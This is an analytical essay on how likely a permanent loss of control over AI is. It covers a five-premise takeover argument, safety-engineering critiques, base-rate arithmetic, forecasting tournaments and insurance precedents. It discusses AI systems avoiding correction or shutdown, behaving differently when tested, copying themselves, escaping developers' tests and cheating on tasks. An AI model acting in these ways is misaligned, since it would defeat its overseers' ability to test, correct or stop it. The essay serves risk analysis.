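People who think AI loss of control is likely enough to plan for argue that emergency managers, security specialists and insurers learned their methods on hazards that people can study from outside and that seldom outwit them for long. A capable AI system might notice when it was being tested, and might act to prevent people from correcting it. Those who make this argument seldom question how well these professionals do their current jobs.

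### What Christiano and Hinton said in November 2026

Paul Christiano gave a blunt version of this view in three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Loss of control can be much milder than the takeover he described, in which AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

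Christiano thinks the chance of AI takeover is about 50% if developers go as fast as they can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano later put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he also pointed out that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people design and train AI systems, and no animal has had that advantage over a more intelligent one.

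AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the insurer Manulife as the lectures' presenting partner, and Manulife's global chief AI officer joined the panel on the second night. At least one large insurer has therefore heard the argument at length, though its sponsorship doesn't show that it agrees.

### The argument in five premises

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out a well-known version of the argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Their version ends in human extinction. A version that ends in permanent loss of control needs roughly these premises:

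1. Training can give an AI system aims that nobody chose.
2. A capable system has reasons to avoid correction, whatever its aims.
3. Its abilities can grow a lot between one test and the next.
4. Copies of it can act together.
5. The first serious failure may leave people no chance to learn from it.

Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding some results and letting training adjust the model. Suppose a phone company rewards a support agent whenever a customer clicks "problem solved". The agent might learn to fix phones, or it might learn to talk customers into clicking. Both earn the same reward, so the company may not find out which it has until people complain. A contributor to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an online debate, argues that no publicly known training technique gives good grounds to think a model cares about real results instead of the signs of success it can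 see. The argument is weaker on how bad these accidental aims would be. A support agent that talks customers into clicking is a nuisance, and it takes more evidence to conclude that a system would have aims incompatible with human control.

An AI system could resist a shutdown without valuing its own survival. A system trying to win a building contract by June can't do so if someone switches it off in May. The argument from instrumental convergence is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long task. It is least convincing for short or limited tasks, since a system that translates one letter and stops has little use for more computing power. Developers might also train systems to accept correction. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that companies have an enormous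 financial incentive to build AI that can run businesses by itself for years.

Rapid growth in ability would make old safety tests a poor guide to new models. Bensinger and colleagues recall that Go programs took a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Christiano thinks AI in general could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. He added that systems already adjust their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately. Nobody can practise running a company that often or that quickly. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano answers that even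 a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that people would have little chance of matching.

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and copies with the same accidental aim might help each other. But having many copies could also protect people. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that if only one copy in 1,000 goes wrong, the others can help to catch it. Suppose three copies must approve every risky action, and each wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one dangerous action in a billion. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will approve one in 1,000, and the second and third copies add no protection. The protection therefore depends largely on how alike the copies' failures would be, and nobody can measure that yet for systems much more capable than today's.

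Engineers usually learn from failures, but sometimes they have to succeed the first time. Byrnes's former colleagues at an engineering firm built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the sensor for heat and radiation on the ground, but not in the sun's atmosphere itself. It worked perfectly because they understood it in detail, and nobody understands a large AI model that well.

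The premise about having no second chance is the easiest to doubt. Failures may come in many sizes, as they did in 2026, and people can learn from the small ones. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that there will be no distinct moment when AI reaches general intelligence, and recommends many imperfect layers of protection. Byrnes replies with an old worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, in which case it doesn't help to test bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size first. This is a good reply if loss of control has such a threshold. Byrnes gives reasons to expect one, mainly that millions of cooperating systems loose in the world would be very unlike anything in a test, but he can't show that it exists.

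Small disagreements about these premises compound. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a 59% chance. At 50% each, the combined chance is 3%. Two people can therefore find each other's estimates for every premise reasonable and still reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of almost twenty. This calculation applies only to a permanent loss of control, since a single copy of an AI could escape for a week without most of these premises being true.

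### A refinery engineer looks at AI

A former ExxonMobil engineer who assessed industrial risks for a living accepts most of this argument in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI essay from December 2025. The essay expresses the engineer's personal view, not MIRI's.

Reliability engineers use a grid much like the one in Britain's risk register. According to the essay, the highest risk that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and gives it a 5% to 10% chance, based on the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. Such a risk falls outside the usual grid. The engineer compares it with the Manhattan Project, which the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere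 was above 3 in a million. Even a 5% chance is about 17,000 times higher than that.

The engineer also estimates that an international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research might reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. A risk of 1 in 20,000 is still about 17 times Compton's limit.

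The most useful idea from the engineer's old field is the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre on the road, but may not notice a flat spare until she needs it. If developers train a model until it stops failing a test for deception, they may get an honest model or one that deceives them more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The engineer also thinks AI companies should copy the field's habit of stating the residual risk, which is the danger left after all precautions. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published a concrete estimate.

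Like insurers, refinery engineers rely on long records. They also have detailed models of how one fault causes another. Neither exists for smarter-than-human AI, so engineers who hold this view think their methods mostly fail there.

The grid makes the argument look more precise than it is. The 5% comes from asking AI experts for their opinions, whereas a refinery's figure for a stuck valve comes from records of valves. The 5% also covers the whole field of AI over an open-ended period, while the grid normally shows yearly risks, as the engineer partly concedes. Still, the conclusion could hold even if the 5% were far too high. A figure a thousand times lower would be 1 in 20,000, and no refinery would accept that risk of an accident that killed everyone in the nearest town.

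### What a systems safety engineer would keep

A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines and campaigns about existential risk from AI has more faith in established safety methods. In this engineer's work, people write instructions assuming that a machine will interpret them in the narrowest and most inconvenient way possible, which is good preparation for AI agents that cheat on their tasks. High-hazard industries also have outsiders challenge a design before anyone uses it, and they hold particular people legally accountable for safety decisions. The engineer would like AI companies to do both.

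On the other hand, this engineer says that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume their methods will transfer unchanged. Some, the engineer says, refuse to recognise AI risk as a problem. AI safety researchers make the opposite mistake when they reject the whole safety engineering tradition because parts of it don't fit AI. The engineer doesn't expect safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) to solve alignment by themselves.

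People in both fields have noticed this gap. In a 2020 talk for the Foresight Institute, an AI safety researcher said that many colleagues hadn't heard of the much larger and older research community on assurance. In a 2024 thread on a professional mailing list, headed *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a safety engineer complained that perhaps only one or two of the people they knew in AI standards work had any experience of AI before they began. Both are personal impressions, but they suggest that some professionals discount loss of control because they don't know the technology, and that some AI researchers dismiss safety engineering for a similar reason.

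### What a critical-systems assessment would require

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes a group of clever people had ever made. Byrnes replies that high-reliability engineering starts from an exact description of what a device should do, and that nobody could write one for an AI system meant to invent a new kind of business. But he also calls these practices the bare minimum for anything that must work the first time, so he concludes that companies aren't ready to build such an AI system.

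Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, come from the other side. They have spent decades on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, and describe the process in eight steps:

| Step | What engineers do | Difficulty with a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the surroundings in which the system will work | Nobody knows where customers will use it |
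| 2 | State what the system must do | It depends on the customer |
| 3 | Look for hazards | They depend on the use |
| 4 | Set safety requirements and acceptable failure rates | Society hasn't agreed on any |
| 5 | Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards | The list of hazards is incomplete |
| 6 | Specify how the system works | Training produces behaviour that nobody specified |
| 7 | Verify that the finished system meets its requirements | Nobody understands its workings well enough |
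| 8 | Argue, with evidence, that the whole is safe enough to use | The earlier steps are missing |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps it relies on. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could push the nose down. If people can miss a hazard like that in a machine they understand, they can certainly do so when they don't understand the machine.

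The most critical systems also need extremely low failure rates, such as one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. No one can test an aircraft for that long, but an AI developer could reach that total by running a million copies of a model for four months. The result would be informative only if the copies behaved the same way in the test as outside it. So systems that recognise tests, which Christiano warns about, are a bigger problem for this method than the number of hours.

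Bloomfield and Rushby think current methods of testing AI from the outside give very low confidence. They would surround the AI with simpler guards that engineers can check thoroughly, as a reactor's protection system monitors a few temperatures and pressures without modelling the whole core. This suits an AI system in a chemical plant, where people know which temperatures are dangerous, but it is harder to say what a guard should measure when an agent is negotiating contracts.

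They also object to the priorities of AI safety. In their view, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus too narrowly on existential risks from malicious users of future systems, and neglect the harm that "fairly good" AI could do to jobs and to trust in institutions. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* gives a practical reason to borrow from aviation and drug regulation: legislators could then target observable failures without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming. The drawback is that this focus leaves out hidden failures, which worry the refinery engineer most.

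### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, thinks the AI industry has taken over the word "safety" and made it meaningless. In a 2025 paper about military AI, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". In cybersecurity, for instance, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful. A military buyer who reads that a model has passed red-teaming might wrongly assume that it meets the older cybersecurity standard.

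Khlaaf and West also object to companies deciding how much risk the public should bear. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. They accuse companies and AI safety organisations of using speculative existential risks and an arms race with China to justify lower standards, while militaries already use unreliable AI to choose targets. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives some support to their complaint about the focus on speculative risks, because it finds that people in the field tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems.

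This criticism is persuasive about language and about who should set the limits. The former ExxonMobil engineer disagrees with Khlaaf about extinction but similarly demands that companies explain what risk they are accepting. But a company's misuse of the word "safety" doesn't make loss of control any less likely. Khlaaf and West also group companies that want to build faster with researchers who want them to stop, and it is hard to see how MIRI's proposed ban would speed up military adoption. Later evidence has also weakened their claim that neural networks can't solve tasks beyond their training data. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his mind about the danger partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

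They insist on assessing each system for a specific use. This makes sense for a targeting tool but is less helpful for loss of control, where the worry is that a general-purpose system will do something outside the uses it was assessed for.

### Who gains from the alarm

Security companies and AI safety organisations can both profit from alarm about AI. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* tells donors that their money has helped produce technical research, governance work, and a book with its own launch campaign. An organisation funded this way would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. Researchers also have reputations to protect, and many of their friends and colleagues share their view.

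Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, that the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might come across an argument on a forum, win a prize for an essay that develops it, and then get a job with people who already believe it. An idea can seem better tested than it is in such a group, because the people who repeat it all learned it in the same place.

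But Khlaaf and West work for the AI Now Institute, which is known for criticising the technology industry. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an assurance method they developed. Emergency managers share training and assumptions, and a director who told her county to prepare for rogue AI might well lose some of her colleagues' respect. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, yet he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which a company racing its competitors would not welcome.

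The views of the two engineers who changed fields are somewhat better evidence than those of people who have spent their whole careers in one field, because the two know the older methods and had little to gain in their old field by doubting them. But they are only two people, and both chose to write about it, whereas a refinery engineer unimpressed by the same argument would probably not have published an essay.

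## Does the historical record tell us how likely loss of control is?

As far as anyone knows, people have never permanently lost control of an AI system. That record implies an annual risk of 17%, about 1%, or far less, depending on which past cases one counts. It is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions of an AI disaster, though it gives little support for thinking the risk is tiny.

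### The arithmetic of something that has never happened

The simple base rate of an event that has never happened is zero, which can't be the right estimate because every kind of disaster has a first time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better estimate in the eighteenth century. Under his method, now called the rule of succession, the chance that the event happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2) after n trials without it.

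Laplace started from complete ignorance. Call the unknown chance per trial p, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. The probability of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, so each quiet trial makes the high values of p less plausible. The new estimate is the average of p, weighted by how plausible each value has become:

∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

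Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Before any trials the estimate is 1/2, and after one quiet trial it is 1/3.

To apply the rule to AI, someone has to decide what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Quiet trials so far | Chance in the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| A year with widely used chatbots | 4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| A year of AI research, since 1956 | 70 | 1/72, or about 1.4% |
| An invention of any kind | 10,000, as a round guess | 1/10,002, or about 0.01% |

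The last figure is a chance per invention, so it isn't strictly comparable with the yearly ones. The length of a trial matters much less than the choice of cases. Counting 48 months without an event, instead of four years, raises the 17% estimate only to about 20%.

The chance of at least one event over the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). That gives 67% for the next ten years if we count from the first popular chatbots and 12% if we count from 1956. The median answer of the American national security officials, 33%, lies between the two.

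The record contains no cases of permanent loss of control, but under a looser definition, the AI agents that escaped from developers' tests in 2026 would count. The general form of Laplace's rule of succession estimates an event's probability as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times the event happened in n trials. If such an event happened in one year out of four, the rule gives 2/6, or a 33% chance per year.

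The rule also works only if the chance stays the same from trial to trial. A sixteen-year-old who has never driven has never crashed a car, but that record doesn't show how safely she will drive. Most of the 70 years of AI research are similarly uninformative, because a chess program from 1975 could not have escaped its owners' control. The four chatbot years are more relevant, but even they mix weak systems with strong ones. The chance in the fifth year could be higher than in the first four if AI systems keep getting more capable, or lower if safeguards improve faster than the systems do.

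Laplace knew that his rule used only the count. He used it to work out the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, then said that anyone who understood the solar system would be far more confident. People who understand AI should also adjust the figure, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

The historical record is even less informative about human extinction, because nobody would be left to document it. Anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was low or people were lucky.

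### Which past cases resemble AI?

Forecasters have good reasons to start from past cases anyway. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* cites a 1993 argument by psychologist Daniel Kahneman and economist Dan Lovallo that estimates based on comparable cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. The best forecasters typically begin with a base rate, then adjust it.

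Freitas-Groff collected dozens of possible base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman AI and sorted them into classes. These are the averages for the 50 years after such an AI system arrives:

| Reference class | Average | Range | A reason to doubt the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% | An asteroid doesn't pursue a goal |
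| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% | It extrapolates from small incidents to billions of deaths |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | almost 0 to 59% | A faulty car is very unlike a misaligned AI system |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% | Someone has to decide which inventions seemed threatening |
| The arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% | Other species didn't design humans |

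A single reference class can support very different estimates of risk, even from the same extinctions. About half of all species of very large animals, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans spread around the world, which suggests a 50% risk for a species that is no longer the most intelligent. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff found no sign that the other seven had driven any species extinct. Averaging over all eight lowers the figure to about 6%, and averaging over roughly 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%.

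The estimate also depends on how one combines the classes. An ordinary weighted average gives about a 4% chance of extinction, while a geometric average, which gives less influence to the highest figures, gives about 0.03%. Freitas-Groff's full range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070.

In a second set of comparisons, estimates of the share of people's current resources that AI systems would control range from 5% to 60%. These are not estimates of loss of control either, because people might hand over the resources willingly and be pleased with the result. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to fall between the extinction figures and the control figures, which is a wide range.

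Critics call this "reference-class tennis", since each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low number. That seems right. An emergency manager who puts the risk from AI at one in a million is treating it like an asteroid, and can then explain why that comparison is the right one. But Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement and calls the work rough, so the averages deserve less attention than the spread.

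### What forecasters and experts predicted in 2022

Instead of choosing a reference class, a planner could ask people with a good forecasting record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly by predicting political and economic events no more than two years ahead. Participants wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, argued in teams for four months, and could win money for persuading others.

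Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, which could not soon be proven wrong, but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

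The sample of experts was skewed. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

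The superforecasters' low figures have a different weakness. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for guessing what other participants would say. The best guessers gave lower estimates of risk, which might reflect better judgement. But superforecasters are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, and they were mainly better at guessing the views of other superforecasters.

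Very small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who gave percentages did. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller among practised forecasters, but nobody had tested that. The difference between 0.38% and 3% may partly reflect how people handle unfamiliar numbers.

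When Hadshar's colleagues asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among ways to prevent such disasters, both gave AI the largest share. A risk professional who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate as grounds for leaving AI out of a plan would therefore be drawing a conclusion that the superforecasters rejected.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

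The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers picked people who disagreed strongly. Each participant had regular video calls with somebody from the other side, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned expert.

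They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned experts. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six experts who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention that governments and the public were paying to AI, rather than the debate.

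Each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain the gap. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. This counts against the idea that risk professionals would worry about loss of control if someone explained it to them, although these sceptics, unlike most underwriters, had volunteered for a long debate.

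The two sides also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the concerned experts saw an 88% chance. But the median concerned expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned experts saw a 40% chance.

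Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, and it arose because the two sides used different historical reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived.

The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. They said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, so its probability shrinks with each step, as it does with the five premises in the previous section. The concerned experts answered that survival would require many things to go right. Multiplying probabilities can make either outcome look unlikely if it is described as a chain of steps. We would need to know more about AI, and in particular whether one failed safeguard is enough for disaster, to judge which description is right.

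A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that worried people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can simply say that it has never happened. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people with an excellent forecasting record. That is a fair reason for caution, though it would be stronger if the record included more predictions about technology decades ahead.

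### Where the sceptics' own test stands

Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body concluding that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The concerned experts gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimated chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

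Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the test would close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The change is small partly because the sceptics started so low. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think she will probably soon raise her estimate to 1%, because even a 50% chance of doing so would require an estimate of at least 0.5% today.

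By late 2026, the evidence met parts of the test but did not clearly meet all of it. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two freely available models had copied themselves in at least half of their trials, but the researchers had asked them to. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still judged models' abilities too weak for loss of control. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in, so that incident doesn't show that an agent can keep running when people are trying to switch it off.

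How close this comes to passing the test depends on what counts as a pass. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked whether a model would pass by starting new copies of itself when one was shut down, or would have to break into secure private computing centres, which would take a team of human engineers. The sceptics' 1% already looks too low if the easier version counts, but if only the harder one does, the test remains open until 2030. A sceptic who sees a model pass the easier version may also reasonably decide that this was not the frightening event she had in mind.

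In 2023, both groups of participants also said that some impressive events, such as AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030, would barely change their estimates of catastrophe. The sceptics put the chance of such solutions at 20%, and the concerned experts at 10%. By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing them in large numbers. Yet Christiano cites this as one of the reasons he became more worried.

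### What the forecasters had got wrong by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened with AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
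| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, were further off than the experts, who expected it in 2030. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests, from 2021 and 2023, in which forecasters also expected slower progress on AI tests than occurred. It adds that experts were even further off, so experts don't always predict AI progress more accurately.

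Across all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have been too optimistic about progress in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

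People who were wrong about AI progress are not necessarily wrong about AI risk. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The four AI results are also closely related, because one improvement in language models can raise several scores at once. They are therefore closer to one or two surprises than to four.

The misses do weaken one argument for low risk, that dangerous AI is a long way off. Hadshar's figures give a rough idea of how much. Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. So even a superforecaster who completely dropped the timing argument would remain below the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens after such systems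 arrive, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

The check also gave some support to relying on history, because individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change. The formula did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But someone who predicts "no flood" every year in a town that floods once a century will be right 99% of the time and still fail to predict the flood.

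### Losses that the professions didn't expect

Insurers have relied before on records from periods with few disasters. When Hurricane Andrew struck southern Florida in August 1992, their claims records came largely from decades when few strong storms had reached that coast. Florida's population had meanwhile grown from about 5 million in 1960 to 13 million in 1990. A 1986 industry study of extreme losses had described hypothetical hurricanes costing $7 billion each. Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion, and at least eleven of them failed.

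A hurricane similar to Andrew had wrecked Miami in 1926, when there was much less property to damage. Before Andrew struck, a few modellers, including Karen Clark in Boston, were already simulating thousands of possible storms and estimating the damage each would do to the houses that now stood there. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, Clark's firm estimated that losses could exceed $13 billion. Most insurers adopted such models afterwards. They could do so because meteorologists understood hurricanes and engineers knew how roofs fail, but no comparable model exists for an AI system that resists control.

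American insurers made a similar mistake with terrorism. Before September 2001, ordinary commercial property policies covered it at no extra charge. The 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center had cost insurers about half a billion dollars, and the 2001 attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Warren Buffett, whose company owned a large reinsurer, told shareholders that the industry had looked at experience (past claims) when it should have looked at exposure (how much it could lose). He admitted that he had seen the danger and done nothing about it.

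American insurers could have found a better reference class abroad. After IRA bombs damaged the City of London in 1992 and 1993, British insurers stopped offering full terrorism cover and the government backed a reinsurer, Pool Re. The loss record looked reassuring to American underwriters only if they left out London.

Regulators and a power company's engineers first designed the Fukushima nuclear plant for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960, and later raised the figure to nearly 6. The tsunami of March 2011 reached roughly 14 metres. Geologists had already found sand far inland from a huge tsunami in the year 869. One such event in about 1,100 years implies a chance of around 3.6% over a plant's 40-year life, which is far too high for a nuclear accident. In 2008, the company calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, and managers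 asked for further study. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, survived because its builders had put it on higher ground.

These cases support alarm about AI less than they first appear to, because each disaster had a precedent. Florida had the hurricane of 1926, Japan had the tsunami of 869, and terrorists had already attacked the World Trade Center once. People relied on records that were too short or too narrow, and they could have seen the risk in a fuller one. No such record exists for permanent loss of control. But in all three cases, professionals treated the absence of large claims as evidence of safety after conditions had changed, and an insurer could make the same mistake with AI.

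### Alarms that history was right to doubt

Many frightening predictions have failed. In 1991, the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and in 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, was still warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Cyberattacks have since closed hospitals and cost companies billions of dollars, but none has been comparable to the attack on Pearl Harbor. A security manager who declined to reorganise her department around the idea in 1995, 2005 and 2015 was right each time. After 35 years without such an attack, Laplace's rule gives about a 2.7% chance of one in the next year. She could reasonably remain doubtful, but she couldn't call such an attack impossible.

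One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration compared the worried experts' scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand, and very little went wrong that night. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary. When people act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have been false or the action may have prevented a disaster. People may have the same argument about AI if loss of control never happens.

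These examples can't show how often warnings of unprecedented losses come true, because they were all picked with hindsight. People remember the warnings about Fukushima because the tsunami came, and the warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" because the phrase was catchy. A fair test would start with every serious warning of this kind from, say, 1990, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

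Even if few warnings come true, whether to prepare depends on how the cost of preparing compares with the losses it prevents. Suppose that 98 of 100 warnings are false and the other two each lead to a $30 billion loss. Someone who dismisses every warning is right 98% of the time. But if preparing costs $100 million per warning and halves the loss when a disaster comes, preparing for all 100 costs $10 billion and saves $30 billion. If only one warning in 1,000 were true, preparing for all 1,000 would cost $100 billion and save $15 billion.

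### When the historical prior is justified

History justifies a low prior when the past cases happened under much the same conditions as the next one, and when there were enough of them for the event to have shown up. The record of ordinary AI failures increasingly meets both requirements. If a bank has processed 2 million loan applications with a model and found 400 serious errors, it has a good estimate of next month's error rate, provided the model and the customers stay roughly the same.

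Permanent loss of control doesn't meet that condition. The systems people worry about are more capable than nearly all of those in the record, and four years is a short time. Someone who knows nothing else about AI could defend a starting estimate of a fraction of a percent or of several percent. A planner who puts the risk at one in a million needs an argument about AI itself, for example that developers can reliably contain such systems. So does a campaigner who puts it at 90%, because most of Freitas-Groff's reference classes don't support even a 50% chance of disaster.

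People's starting estimates still affect what they conclude after seeing new evidence. Suppose a test result is ten times more likely if loss of control is a real danger than if it isn't. Someone who began at 1% should move to about 9%, and someone who began at 0.01% should move to only 0.1%. Both have updated correctly, but the second person may still feel safe leaving AI off the list. If the 0.01% came from counting 10,000 inventions, mostly things like zips and tin openers, then a poor comparison has kept that person's estimate low despite the new evidence.

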